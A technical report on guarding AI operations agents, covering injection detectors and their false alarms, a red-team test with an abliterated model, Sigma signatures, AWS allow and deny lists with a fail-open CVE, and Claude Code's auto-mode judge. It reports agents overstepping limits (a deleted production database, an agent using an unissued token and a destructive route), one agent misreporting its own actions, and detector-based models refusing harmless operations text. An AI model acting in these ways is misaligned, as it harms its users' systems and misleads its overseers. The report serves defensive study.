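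Harmless text with suspicious wording is even harder to classify. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1), but it flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that came from public sources. None of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of those prompts.

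The prompts were chosen to provoke false alarms, so the false-alarm rate of one third isn't an estimate for everyday traffic. Training on more harmless examples of this kind eliminated nearly all false alarms on the prompts written for the benchmark, but most of those on the public prompts remained.

A few words can cause a false alarm. On another set of harmless prompts, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the detector Granite flagged 1.77% of those with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard flagged none. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding one trigger word raised refusals by 40% to 50% in models trained to resist injection and in separate guard systems.

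*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) also describes models trained to resist injection, with examples close to operations work. One model refused documentation about ignoring whitespace when comparing files, because of the word "ignore". It also refused instructions for overriding a default timeout. Such words are common in operations text, such as kubectl's `--ignore-not-found` option.

### One engineer's guardrail on AWS

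*Five Layers Between Your AI Agent and a Production Outage* (Potluri, 2026) describes filtering requests to an agent that manages Amazon cloud resources with Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's managed service for screening text to and from a model. When tuned to catch every dangerous action in a set of 100 prompts, the filter had a false-positive rate of 40% and blocked requests such as listing resources and adding capacity in staging. Potluri then let read-only and staging operations skip the filter, and the rate fell to 18%.

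The 1% false-positive rate of Potluri's final version corresponds to one wrongly blocked prompt out of all 100, although only 40 of the prompts were harmless. If the earlier rates use the same denominator, the first filter blocked every harmless prompt, and the version with the exemption blocked 45% of them. According to the article's subtitle, a single guardrail also missed 18 of 60 dangerous actions, which doesn't fit a filter tuned to miss none. The article is best read as one team's report that a text filter was unusable until most harmless work bypassed it.

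*Parallax* (2026) describes a similar result with a different system. When an injection detector checked every type of agent action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, 14 of them because of the detector. The system blocked none after a model instead evaluated the types of action that the detector handled badly.

An exemption for staging is safe only if the label that identifies staging is accurate. PocketOS's agent was working on a staging task when it deleted the production database. Potluri also found that the filter never received the agent's tool calls, so an agent could write a harmless sentence and then call a delete operation. AWS describes the same gap on its security blog and recommends checking a tool's parameters separately before each call.

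### Red Hat's test on OpenShift

In May 2026, Roy Belio of Red Hat published *Testing infrastructure red teaming with abliterated models*, which compares a detector with limits set by the platform. He ran OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, and sent it 91 hostile prompts in each of three configurations. The first had no added controls. The second ran the agent's commands in a separate pod without credentials and restricted that pod's network access. The third added ProtectAI v2 to screen incoming prompts.

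Belio used a model whose ability to refuse had been removed, so that only the controls could stop an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused every attack prompt he tried. The success rates below therefore compare the controls and don't predict how often an ordinary agent would comply.

| Type of attack | No added controls | Separate pod and network limits | Detector added |
|---|---|---|---|
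| Stealing credentials | 50–67% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaining control of the cluster | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiding instructions in an encoding | 56% | 11% | 0% |
| Escaping the sandbox | 50% | 38% | 0% |
| Misusing tools | 17–40% | 20–38% | 17–50% |
| Planting instructions in the agent's memory | 25–67% | 17–25% | 33–50% |

The platform's limits stopped credential theft because the commands ran in an environment without credentials. The detector blocked the remaining encoded prompts and sandbox escapes, but it let through plainly worded requests for harmful operations because it was trained to find attempts to override a model's instructions.

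The increases in the last two rows probably mean little. Belio divided the 91 prompts among 15 kinds of probe, or about six each, so one prompt can change a rate by more than 15 percentage points.

The test also favoured the detector, because every attack arrived in the prompt, where the detector could scan it. Belio reports no test on harmless prompts, so his results don't show how often the detector would block them. The same detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results in Liu's test, which makes it a bad candidate for screening logs.

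Some of the platform's success wouldn't carry over to a repair agent either. The network limits protected the cluster by blocking the commands' access to the Kubernetes API server, which an agent needs to repair deployments.

### Harmless requests that lead to dangerous commands

All of Belio's prompts were attacks. Anthropic gives four reasons why agents issue dangerous commands, and only one of them, prompt injection, involves hostile text in the agent's input. Overeager actions and honest mistakes can follow from an ordinary request.

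In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to cancel a job. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips it. The PocketOS deletion also began with a routine task, and Grigorev's began with a request to remove duplicates.

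Even an input rail with a miss rate of zero would correctly pass all four requests. Screening the tool results wouldn't help, because a list of jobs or a failed check contains no planted instruction. A team could tighten the rail until it refused any request to cancel or clean up something, but most of the requests it blocked would have turned out as the user wanted.

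## Sigma rules used to block commands

A check on the command itself works the same way whether the request behind it was hostile or ordinary. The fastest such check is a signature. Aurora takes 37 of its signatures from SigmaHQ, the project behind Sigma, an open format that security teams use to describe suspicious log entries and share the descriptions. Sigma rules normally run after an event and alert an analyst, but Aurora runs them before a command executes and blocks it if a rule matches.

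### What a Sigma rule contains

Companies collect their logs in a SIEM (a security information and event management system), which searches them for signs of an attack. Each SIEM has its own query language, so a search written for one product usually doesn't work in another. A Sigma rule is a short text file that a converter translates into a particular product's query language. SigmaHQ's public collection has more than 3,000 rules.

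Generic detection rules in the collection describe a technique, regardless of who uses it. Emerging-threat rules describe a specific campaign or piece of malware. Threat-hunting rules are deliberately broader and give an analyst a starting point.

A Linux rule from 2019, which SANS Internet Storm Center reproduces in full, detects the removal of a file's immutable attribute. Even the root user cannot change or delete a file with this attribute without first removing the attribute with the chattr program. Administrators use the attribute to protect important files, and intruders remove it to tamper with them.

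| Field | Value in this rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Title and identifier | Remove Immutable File Attribute, plus a unique code | Identifies the rule |
| Status | Experimental | Gives the rule's maturity |
| Tags | Defence evasion, T1222 | Link the rule to MITRE ATT&CK, where T1222 covers changes to file permissions |
| Log source | Linux, auditd | Tells the converter which records to search |
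| Selection | Record type is EXECVE, program name contains `chattr`, first argument contains `-i` | Lists the values to look for, all of which must be present |
| Condition | The selection matches | Combines the selections when a rule has more than one |
| False positives | Administrators working with immutable files, for instance for backups | Describes harmless activity that also matches |
| Level | Medium | Gives the severity of a match |

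The level has five possible values, from informational to critical. In the version of the format that the Wazuh security platform uses, the note on false positives is optional, so a rule without one may still match plenty of harmless activity.

According to Kaspersky, a log source can specify a category of records, a product and a service. The chattr rule specifies a product (Linux) and a service (auditd, the Linux audit system). It matches EXECVE records, which auditd writes when a program starts. Many other rules instead specify the category "process creation", which covers program-start records from any tool. Red Canary says that a wide range of free and commercial tools collect such records, including the relationships between processes.

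Field names vary too. Nextron Systems' *Demystifying SIGMA Log Sources* (2023) explains that rules keep close to the original logs and leave the system that runs them to translate field names. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024) notes that Sigma's CommandLine field is named `process.command_line` in Elastic's schema. Sigma has no matching engine of its own, and Velociraptor (2023) warns that rule writers need to keep the target system in mind. Support for the format also varies. For example, Kaspersky's endpoint agent doesn't support one of Sigma's modifiers, which change how a rule compares text.

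A rule can therefore be correct and still never fire. Security Onion's *Sigma Logsource Coverage*, written for users of a security monitoring platform, says that the platform has to collect the records the rule needs and that the conversion has to map the rule's fields to the stored ones. A matcher on proposed commands has trouble meeting both requirements, because the records don't exist yet and most of the fields have nothing to map to.

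### From a recorded event to a proposed command

An EXECVE record lists the program and each argument separately. Before a command runs, a matcher like Aurora's has only a line of text, so somebody has to rewrite the rule's selection as a regular expression.

Suppose an agent uses grep to search a server's command history for the text `chattr -i`. Auditd records grep as the program, so the original rule doesn't match. A regular expression that looks for `chattr -i` anywhere in the line does match, so it blocks a harmless search. An engineer can restrict the pattern to places where a command begins, but one shell line can contain several commands, which makes those places harder to identify.

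The conversion also causes misses. If the agent runs a script that calls chattr, auditd writes a record for chattr as well as for the script, and the original rule matches. The proposed command contains only the name of the script, so the converted rule does not match.

Many rules also depend on the parent process, the program that started the one being checked. Intezer's *SOC Level Up* explains a Windows rule that matches when svchost, cmd or PowerShell starts mshta, a program that runs small applications written as web pages. If a converter drops the parent condition, the rule matches every use of mshta. If it keeps the condition but has no value for the parent, the rule never matches.

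Rules that exclude certain parent processes have the opposite problem. If the matcher has no value for the parent, it can't apply the exclusion, so the rule also matches the harmless commands it was meant to skip. Whoever converts the rules therefore has to check how each one behaves without the parent field.

The harness could fill in the parent process, but the value would be nearly the same for every command because the harness's own shell starts them all. Elastic's *Potential Reverse Shell via Suspicious Child Process*, a Linux rule in Elastic's own format, lists bash and other common shells as suspicious parents. Every command that an agent runs through bash meets that condition, so checking the parent no longer narrows what the rule matches.

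The user is a similar case. A command's text usually doesn't include the account that will run it, but the harness has this information. Since the account rarely changes, a condition on the user will match almost all of the agent's commands or almost none.

A check made before a command runs has no record of what the program did. *Linux Reverse Shell Indicator* (Roth, 2021) detects reverse shells from network connection records and matches when bash connects to a remote address, whatever command caused the connection. Elastic's rule requires both a suspicious program start and a network connection, and it ignores connections that stay on the same machine. Without a connection record, a matcher has to recognise each way of writing a command that would open a connection.

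Rules convert best when their conditions concern only the program and its arguments. Aurora's 37 rules are about 1% of the SigmaHQ collection. A small share is reasonable for a tool that checks shell commands because, according to Timescale's *Core Concepts*, the collection also covers Windows, macOS, cloud services and network traffic.

An operator could avoid some of these losses by building an artificial record from the proposed command, with the program, arguments, user and parent in separate fields, and passing it to a real Sigma engine. Timescale describes RSigma, an engine that implements version 2.1.0 of the Sigma specification and can run the whole SigmaHQ collection unchanged. This approach would prevent the false block on grep if the harness split the shell line correctly. The record still couldn't include the programs a script would start or the connections those programs would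 open.

### Why a good alert can be a bad block

An analyst who receives a false alert from the chattr rule can close it within a few minutes, after checking who removed the attribute and whether a backup was running. If the same rule is used to block commands, a false match stops legitimate work.

Administrators sometimes make a server's DNS settings file immutable so that other software can't overwrite it. If the file contains a wrong address, an agent has to remove the immutable attribute before correcting it, and the rule would block this. The rule's false-positive note treats administrators' work as an exception, but an operations agent does this work all day. A much larger share of matches is therefore likely to be false alarms for the agent than for a company's computers as a whole.

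SOC Prime's guide for rule authors describes a related mistake, in which an attacker uploads a malicious file through a web page at `/info.php` and an author writes a rule that matches every request to that page. Most visits to the page are presumably legitimate, so SOC Prime calls the rule incorrect and concludes that no valid Sigma rule is possible in this case. A pattern that matches every `kubectl delete` has the same defect, because most deletions are routine. An organisation may still want to forbid all deletions, but that is a decision about its own systems and belongs in its policy list.

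False blocks also add up across rules. Suppose each of 37 rules matches one harmless command in 2,000, independently of the others. An investigation of 40 harmless commands would have about a 52% chance of at least one false block. Many rules are far more precise, because ordinary repairs don't resemble the activity they detect, such as cryptocurrency mining. But a few broad rules are enough to make false blocks a problem.

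Sigma's fields give only limited help in finding broad rules. According to SIEM Rules, which summarises the specification, the level field describes how critical a triggered rule is. The format has no standard field for how often a rule is wrong. A rule for a catastrophic attack can be rated critical and still produce mostly false alarms.

Practitioners nevertheless use the level as a rough filter. Nextron Systems' *Sigma*, a manual for the company's own security products, advises against turning on every rule. It recommends starting with critical rules, then adding high ones, testing medium ones individually, and leaving out low and informational ones. (One of these products, Aurora, is a different program from Arvo AI's Aurora.) By default, Security Onion imports high and critical rules whose status is stable or test, along with the emerging-threat rules. The published chattr rule would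 fail both the level and status conditions, because it is medium and experimental.

Both companies chose these filters for alerts, and blocking needs a stricter filter. A sensible first step is to run each rule over the agent's past commands without blocking anything and read the matches. If most of the matches are repairs, the rule can still serve as an alert. An exception for particular files or servers may make it possible to keep a useful rule, but every exception lets through dangerous commands that fit it.

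### Rules for kubectl and cloud commands

Sigma rules for cloud services often use a different log source from rules for shells. The main example in Panther's *Sigma Rules* detects when someone changes or deletes a firewall rule in Google Cloud. It searches Google's audit logs, which record requests to the cloud's API. An entry appears only after the API has received the request, so the rule matches too late to stop the command on the agent's machine.

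A rule that searches a Kubernetes audit log can't prevent a deletion either, because the API server writes the log entries after kubectl has sent the request. The rule can still alert a team quickly, which helps if the deletion is reversible.

Audit logs have an advantage over command text because they record the operation regardless of which client sent the request. A rule on an audit log could have recognised the PocketOS deletion even though the agent sent it with curl, but only after the deletion had happened.

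To use the Google rule before execution, an engineer would have to identify the commands that can cause the operation it detects. Google's command-line client has separate commands for changing and deleting firewall rules. A direct web request can also change or delete them, and so can Terraform, whose command may not mention a firewall. The engineer would therefore have to replace one audit-log rule with a set of text patterns, which would probably miss some commands.

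The converted patterns would also block ordinary work. Panther's example and the chattr rule both have false-positive notes that mention administrators. An agent repairing a service cut off by a faulty firewall rule has to change that rule, and its command may have the same text as an intruder's.

For Kubernetes, admission control is a better place for such a rule. An admission controller receives the operation, the object and the identity of the caller in separate fields, before the change takes effect. A condition written for those fields in an audit log would need much less rewriting for an admission controller than for a command line. But admission control doesn't apply to requests that only read objects, so role-based access control has to stop an agent from reading a stored password.

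SigmaHQ's list of related projects also includes Agent Threat Rules, an open rule format for threats to AI agents, with a tool that exports its rules to Sigma. The project covers prompt injection, poisoned tools and the theft of data from an agent's context. These attacks are a different problem from an agent with valid credentials deleting something by mistake.

### What signatures do well

Signature matching doesn't use a model, so it is fast and costs nothing per command. A planted instruction that misleads an LLM judge has no effect on a regular expression, though it may still lead the agent to issue a command that no pattern covers.

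A signature also gives the same result for the same command every time, so an engineer can run a new rule on a month of past commands and see exactly which ones it would have blocked. An LLM judge may change its answer between two runs, or after its provider updates the model.

This holds only while the rules stay the same. SIEM Rules lists changes to a rule's detection section as one reason to update its "modified" date. Aurora keeps its own copy of the SigmaHQ rules, so a correction in the public collection takes effect in Aurora only when that copy changes. To reproduce an old block, an operator needs the version of the rule that was active at the time.

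Every block comes from a named rule, so a mistaken block is fairly easy to fix. An engineer can look up the rule, read its false-positive note and compare its selection with the command. If the rule is too broad, the engineer can narrow or disable it without affecting the others, and can report the false positive to SigmaHQ so that other users benefit. By contrast, changing an LLM judge's prompt to fix one mistake may alter its decisions on unrelated commands.

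### What signatures miss

A signature matches the text of a command, but differently written commands can have the same effect. SpecterOps' *Part 10* (2023) reproduces a SigmaHQ rule that detects the use of the sc.exe tool to create a Windows service. The rule links to a separate one for creating a service with PowerShell. Both methods create a service, but each needs its own pattern.

After a command is blocked, an agent may try a different one to finish its task, even if it isn't deliberately evading the rules as an attacker would. Signatures that cover only the usual way of doing something can therefore miss the agent's second attempt.

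Signatures also catch only behaviour that somebody has already described. Arvo AI leaves new threats, and those that depend on context, to Aurora's LLM judge. Coverage can be low even for familiar commands. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 22 regular expressions, which caught only 17.27% of the dangerous commands but blocked no harmless ones. These weren't Sigma rules, and a larger set would probably catch more. But the usual way to catch more is to add broader patterns, which are the most likely to block repair commands.

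More rules wouldn't help with a command that is right for one target and wrong for another. Suppose the agent removes the immutable attribute from two files on the same server. One holds the faulty DNS settings it has to correct, and the other is a backup that an administrator locked to prevent accidental deletion. The chattr rule matches both commands, so it would block the repair along with the mistake. An engineer could add an exception for the DNS file, but only after learning which files on that server matter and why, and a shared rule can't contain that information.

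## The AWS API MCP Server and lists of allowed and forbidden operations

Some commands are acceptable only on certain organisations' systems, and often only the organisation itself knows which commands it should allow. It can record these rules in a policy list. The AWS API MCP Server, an open-source program from Amazon Web Services, includes such a list. The server lets an AI assistant run commands for AWS's command-line client with the credentials of the person who started the server. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools.

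AWS now recommends a managed replacement for the AWS API MCP Server. The older server is still useful to study because its policy is simple and AWS has published details of a fault that disabled the policy.

### What the server checks

The agent passes each command as text to a tool called `call_aws`. The server parses the text and rejects anything that isn't a valid command for AWS's client, so the agent can't use the tool to start an arbitrary program. The server also always blocks six valid operations because they can start risky processes on the user's machine.

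The user can add further restrictions, which are all off by default. In read-only mode, the server runs an operation only if it appears on a list of known read-only operations. A second setting makes the server ask the user before it runs any operation not on that list. The user can also write a policy file with a denylist of operations that never run and a consent list of operations that run only after the user agrees.

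"Read-only" refers only to an operation's effect on AWS. A read-only operation can still write files on the user's computer, and its output can contain credentials. The consent settings require a client that can prompt the user and a user who is there to answer, so they suit an engineer at a keyboard better than an agent that responds to alerts at night.

AWS also advises against connecting the server to data that outsiders can write, such as logs containing raw user input. Such data is hard to avoid when investigating outages. For untrusted data, AWS recommends narrowly limited credentials and a client in which a person checks commands.

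### Rules on operations and rules on text

An entry in the policy file consists of the client's name, a service and an operation, as in `aws rds delete-db-instance`. The server compares the entry with the service and operation in the agent's command and ignores the arguments, including the name of the database.

A regular expression that forbids `delete-db-instance` might also block a command that only searches a log for that text, as with the grep search for `chattr -i`. A rule that checks the parsed operation avoids this mistake, and it shouldn't be affected by spacing or the order of options, which a regular expression has to allow for.

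Because the lists ignore a command's arguments, one entry for deleting databases covers both staging and production, and the user has to forbid both or neither. A regular expression could match a production database by name, if the name appears in the command.

The server's lists also require exact matches. AWS's sample policy needs five entries to forbid five kinds of deletion in IAM, such as deleting a user or a role. A regular expression could cover every operation whose name begins with "delete", including those AWS adds later. AWS describes the lack of wildcards as a current limitation. A misspelt entry would match nothing. AWS suggests turning on debug logging to see how the server parses a command.

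The policy also applies only to commands that go through the server. If the agent also has a shell, it can reach AWS with the ordinary client or with a direct web request, which is how the PocketOS agent reached Railway.

### Denylist, allowlist and default

A check with both kinds of list usually consults the denylist first, then the allowlist, and applies a default to everything else.

| On the denylist? | On the allowlist? | Default | Decision |
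|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Any | Block |
| No | Yes | Any | Allow |
| No | No | Block | Block |
| No | No | Ask | Wait for a person |
| No | No | Allow | Allow |

Checking the denylist first lets an administrator write a broad permission and then make exceptions to it. For example, the allowlist might permit every database operation while the denylist forbids deleting a database. If the allowlist were checked first, the broad permission would override the exception.

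In Aurora, a command that matches the organisation's allowlist still has to pass the signatures and the judge, whereas in Claude Code a matching allow rule normally lets the command run without an approval prompt. An entry that is too broad does more damage in Claude Code's design because it removes the approval prompt.

A denylist allows operations by default, so it misses any dangerous operation its author forgot, while an allowlist blocks by default, so it also blocks any harmless operation its author forgot. A team will probably notice a false block the first time it happens and can fix it by adding one entry. It may not notice a gap in the denylist until the agent has already deleted something.

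With only a policy file, AWS's server allows every operation that the user hasn't listed. Read-only mode instead blocks every operation that isn't on an allowlist maintained by AWS. The difference matters because anyone writing a denylist has so many operations to consider. AWS says the server's managed replacement can call more than 15,000. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists for agents did not fully block what they were meant to block. A denylist is a reasonable way to forbid a few well-understood operations but a poor way to define everything an agent may do.

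### Two customers with different rules

Suppose a company runs one repair agent for two tenants (customers who share the software but have separate accounts and rules). One is an online shop. Its web servers hold no data, and AWS automatically replaces any that disappear. The other is a clinic whose old records program keeps the only copy of some data on the servers' own disks.

The shop has an engineer on call, so its default is to ask. The clinic has nobody to ask at night, so its default is to block. The agent may propose any of these four commands for either tenant:

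| Operation | Shop | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| `aws rds describe-db-instances` (list databases) | On the allowlist, so it runs | On the allowlist, so it runs |
| `aws ec2 terminate-instances` (remove servers permanently) | On the allowlist, so it runs | On the denylist, so the check blocks it |
| `aws rds reboot-db-instance` (restart a database) | On neither list, so it waits for the engineer | On neither list, so the check blocks it |
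| `aws rds delete-db-instance` (delete a database) | On the denylist, so the check blocks it | On the denylist, so the check blocks it |

A signature shared by both tenants could handle the first and last operations, but not the removal of servers, which is a routine repair at the shop and a disaster at the clinic. If each tenant issues half of these commands, the signature misclassifies half of them whether it matches them or not. A more precise pattern wouldn't help, because the two tenants' commands may differ only in a server's identifier.

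To apply the right list, the harness has to identify which tenant a command belongs to. It should get this from the session or the credentials and never from text that the model writes, since a confused or misled agent could otherwise select the looser list. Separate credentials for each tenant limit the damage if the harness still applies the wrong list, because the shop's credentials can't remove the clinic's servers.

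AWS warns that each instance of the AWS API MCP Server should serve a single user with dedicated credentials, so the company would have to run two instances, one for each tenant. The policy file has a fixed location in the home directory, so two instances under the same operating-system account would presumably read the same policy. The company could avoid this by giving each instance its own operating-system account or container.

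An organisation can use the same arrangement for staging and production if they are in separate AWS accounts. The production instance can forbid deleting databases while the staging instance allows it. This provides some of the control over targets that the policy file lacks, but it relies on each account containing only what its owners think it contains.

Separate lists take more work to maintain than shared signatures. A gap in the clinic's denylist remains until someone responsible for the clinic notices it.

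### The policy that failed to load

On 23 July 2026, AWS disclosed a vulnerability in the server's policy check. According to AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), at startup the server loads the data it needs to enforce the policy. If loading failed, the server kept running and skipped the check on every request until the process ended. It could then run operations on the denylist, as well as operations on the consent list without anyone's consent.

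OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3549* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, adds that the server skipped the check silently and that the default configuration was vulnerable. The entry lists 69 affected versions. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.3.47 and advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to restart the server if it had started with a poor connection. NVD's *CVE-2026-16584 Detail* (2026), the record in the US government's vulnerability database, gives AWS's severity score of 7.3 out of 10 and classes the flaw as "Non-exit on Failed Initialization", meaning that a program keeps running after part of its setup has failed.

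IAM continued to work throughout, so an agent with a read-only role still couldn't delete a database. But an agent with administrator credentials could, and its user had no obvious sign that the denylist had stopped working.

A judge that times out and fails open lets one command through, but this flaw turned a brief fault at startup into a gap that could last for weeks. In the earlier example, an agent issues ten dangerous commands a month and a check stops nine of them. If the fault occurred when the server started on the first of the month and nobody restarted it, the check would stop none. Engineers also tend to restart software during outages, when the connection is most likely to be poor.

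If missing data leaves the list empty, an allowlist that blocks by default stops every operation, while a denylist lets every operation through. This may explain why AWS says the flaw affects only servers running without "the fail-closed modes". The bulletin doesn't name these modes, but read-only mode is a likely candidate, since it runs only the operations on its list.

A server that can't load its policy should refuse to start. Failing closed is much less disruptive at startup than in the middle of a repair, because the agent usually hasn't changed anything yet. The engineer gets an error message and can fix the connection or take over by hand.

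An operator can also test for this kind of failure without waiting for a bulletin. The denylist can include one harmless operation that the agent never needs, and a script can attempt it each time the server starts. If the operation runs, the server isn't enforcing the denylist.

### Lists inside IAM

AWS made the managed replacement, the AWS MCP Server, generally available on 6 May (AWS, 2026). According to its user guide (AWS, 2026), the server adds two labels to each request to show that it came through an MCP server and which one. It then forwards the request to the service concerned, such as storage or databases, which checks it against the customer's IAM rules.

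An administrator can write an IAM rule that applies only to labelled requests. In an example from AWS, an agent may read stored files but not delete them. The rule against deletion doesn't affect a person who uses the same credentials directly. Unlike the older server's policy file, IAM rules can also use wildcards and name particular resources.

IAM rules can also stop working. Customers could once block the managed server by denying certain IAM actions that existed only for it. AWS has since changed how the server handles permissions and warns that rules based on those actions "no longer have any effect". A customer who hasn't read the warning may still have a rule that appears to block the agent but doesn't. The test with a harmless forbidden operation would also detect this, if the operator repeats it after AWS makes changes.

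### How allowlists widen

Users can also make a list ineffective through ordinary edits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever program the agent gives it. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

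Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. In the first case, 48% of active users had a rule that allowed practically anything, and in the second, about 24% did. Even 24% is a large minority of users whose allowlists no longer restricted much.

The likely cause is that a missing allow rule interrupts the user's work immediately, while a rule that is too broad causes no trouble until the agent issues a dangerous command, which may never happen. A narrow rule may also cover only one variant of a command, so the next variant brings another prompt. Users therefore have a reason to add and broaden rules every day but rarely have a reason to remove one.

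Anthropic published these figures in a post that argues for replacing prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual rules work poorly. The figures also come from developers who set rules for their own sessions. An operations team that reviews changes to a shared list might do better, but its engineers would face the same pressure whenever a missing entry delayed a repair.

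The consent list in AWS's server can cause approval fatigue, where users approve prompts without considering them carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users are more likely to consider each prompt carefully if the consent list has three entries than if it has three hundred.

An organisation can slow the widening of an allow list by giving new rules an expiry date and requiring a second person to approve broad ones. Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code. It also matters who can edit the list. AWS's policy file is in the user's home directory, where an agent with a shell under the same user account could change it.

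### Rules in a file and rules in a gate

Many teams write their rules for coding agents in a file, usually called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that the agents read at the start of a session. These rules work only if the model follows them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested such a file alongside a gate that enforces its rules.

Dhuri ran four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) on small programming tasks, with the agents' own permission prompts turned off. Each agent worked with no file, with a 278-word rules file, or with a neutral file of about the same length. Three of the agents also did tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary:

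- A service refused a request, while an older route marked "do not use" would have worked.
- The agent's token didn't work for the job, a more powerful token was in a file that the task didn't need, and the documentation described a destructive administrative route.
- A planted instruction told the agent to send its token to another address.
- A file recommended an invented software package.

The second of these closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. For each boundary, Dhuri added a matching rule to the rules file.

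The gate, a filter between the agent and a simulated service, covered the first three boundaries. It checked each request against a fixed table of forbidden requests, without using a model, and blocked and logged any match.

| Condition | Runs | Runs with a forbidden request | Runs in which the request reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, no file | 45 | 3 | 0 |
| Gate, rules file | 45 | 2 | 0 |
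| No gate, neutral file | 45 | 7 | 7 |

The service itself rejected the requests in three of the last seven runs. OpenCode made all 11 requests behind the gate and accounted for six of the seven runs without the gate.

These numbers can't show whether the rules file prevents crossings. Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions without the gate as well, but an error in the script left those runs out. The difference between three attempts and two is also far too small to mean anything. The gate had a perfect record partly because Dhuri had listed every forbidden request in advance. In real operations, it would have the same gaps as any other denylist.

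One result does suggest that written rules influence behaviour. On the second boundary, OpenCode used the more powerful token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, which told agents never to use a credential they hadn't been given for the task, OpenCode tried to use such a token in only one of five runs, and the gate blocked it. Dhuri acknowledges that five runs per condition are too few to prove an effect.

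In all five runs without a file, the gate alone had not stopped OpenCode from using that token. The gate's table listed forbidden routes, and the agent used the token on routes that weren't listed. The written rule covered this kind of behaviour, but the gate's author had not added an entry for it. A gate could also check tokens, but someone would have to specify which token belonged to which task.

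OpenCode tried the destructive route in only one run with the rules file, and the gate refused seven requests. The agent then reported that the rules file required a second person's confirmation, which it didn't have, even though it had already made the requests.

The rules file also lowered Codex CLI's score on ordinary work. It passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without a file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file. One rule required certain requests to carry a unique key, so that a repeated request wouldn't take effect twice. Another limited the agent to implementing what the task required. Codex CLI added the key where the tasks didn't require it, and failed tests that followed Dhuri's reading of the tasks. With the same file, the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

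A gate with fixed rules would have treated all four agents alike, so it is the better place to block the few operations that must never run. The file is more useful for preferences and for broad principles that can't be written as a list.

AWS's managed server currently labels only the requests that go through it, and the rules file that AWS recommends tells the agent to use the server for AWS calls. An agent that also has a shell and the same credentials could ignore that instruction and send requests without a label. An administrator can instead enforce the use of a server. One of AWS's sample rules denies operations on its Kubernetes service unless they come through a particular MCP server. If the agent has its own credentials, a similar rule on those credentials would block every request that bypasses the server.

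## Claude Code's auto mode, where a model judges each action

A policy list can forbid every database deletion, but it can't distinguish a deletion the user requested from one the agent initiated. Claude Code's auto mode uses an LLM judge to make that distinction, in place of prompts asking the user to approve each command.

Auto mode began as a research preview on one subscription plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November, it was the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Runs without a user, such as a repair that a script starts after an alert, begin in manual mode. In these runs, manual mode denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. A team that wants the model to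 judge an unattended agent's actions therefore has to turn on auto mode.

### Which actions reach the judge

Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and code searches, run without the judge. So do commands that match a narrow allow rule.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without the judge, because Anthropic doesn't want routine coding to wait and users can review the edits through version control.
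- The judge checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

An operations agent changes clusters and cloud accounts mainly through the shell, so most of its dangerous commands should reach the judge. Allow rules can let some of them run without being judged. For example, a rule that permits a certain script may also permit a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands, but using it adds delay. Deny rules apply before the judge, and the judge can't override them.

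### A quick answer, then reasoning

The judge first produces a single token, yes to block or no to allow. Its last instruction is to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the command runs immediately. If the answer is yes, the judge receives the same text again, except that the last instruction is now to reason carefully before answering. Claude Code blocks the command only if the second answer is also yes.

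Most harmless commands therefore wait for the judge to generate only one token. The call with reasoning also needs less computation, because the provider can reuse its processing of the text the two calls share. In Aurora, by contrast, a reasoning model used as the judge reasons about every command.

The judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If Sonnet 5 isn't available, Claude Code usually uses the agent's own model, so the judge may repeat the agent's mistakes. The same can happen in an Aurora installation with no separate judge model. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now check actions as part of the agent's own model requests.

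The judge fails closed, and Anthropic warns that a company proxy that cuts responses short can cause blocks.

### What counts as permission

The judge's prompt lists actions to block. The current list includes production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage, `terraform destroy` and draining a cluster's nodes. It also includes deleting a database or similar resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name.

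Users can clear most of these blocks by asking for the action. Whether an action is overeager therefore depends on what the user authorised, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so an agent has to infer it. Anthropic's prompt tells the judge to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction.

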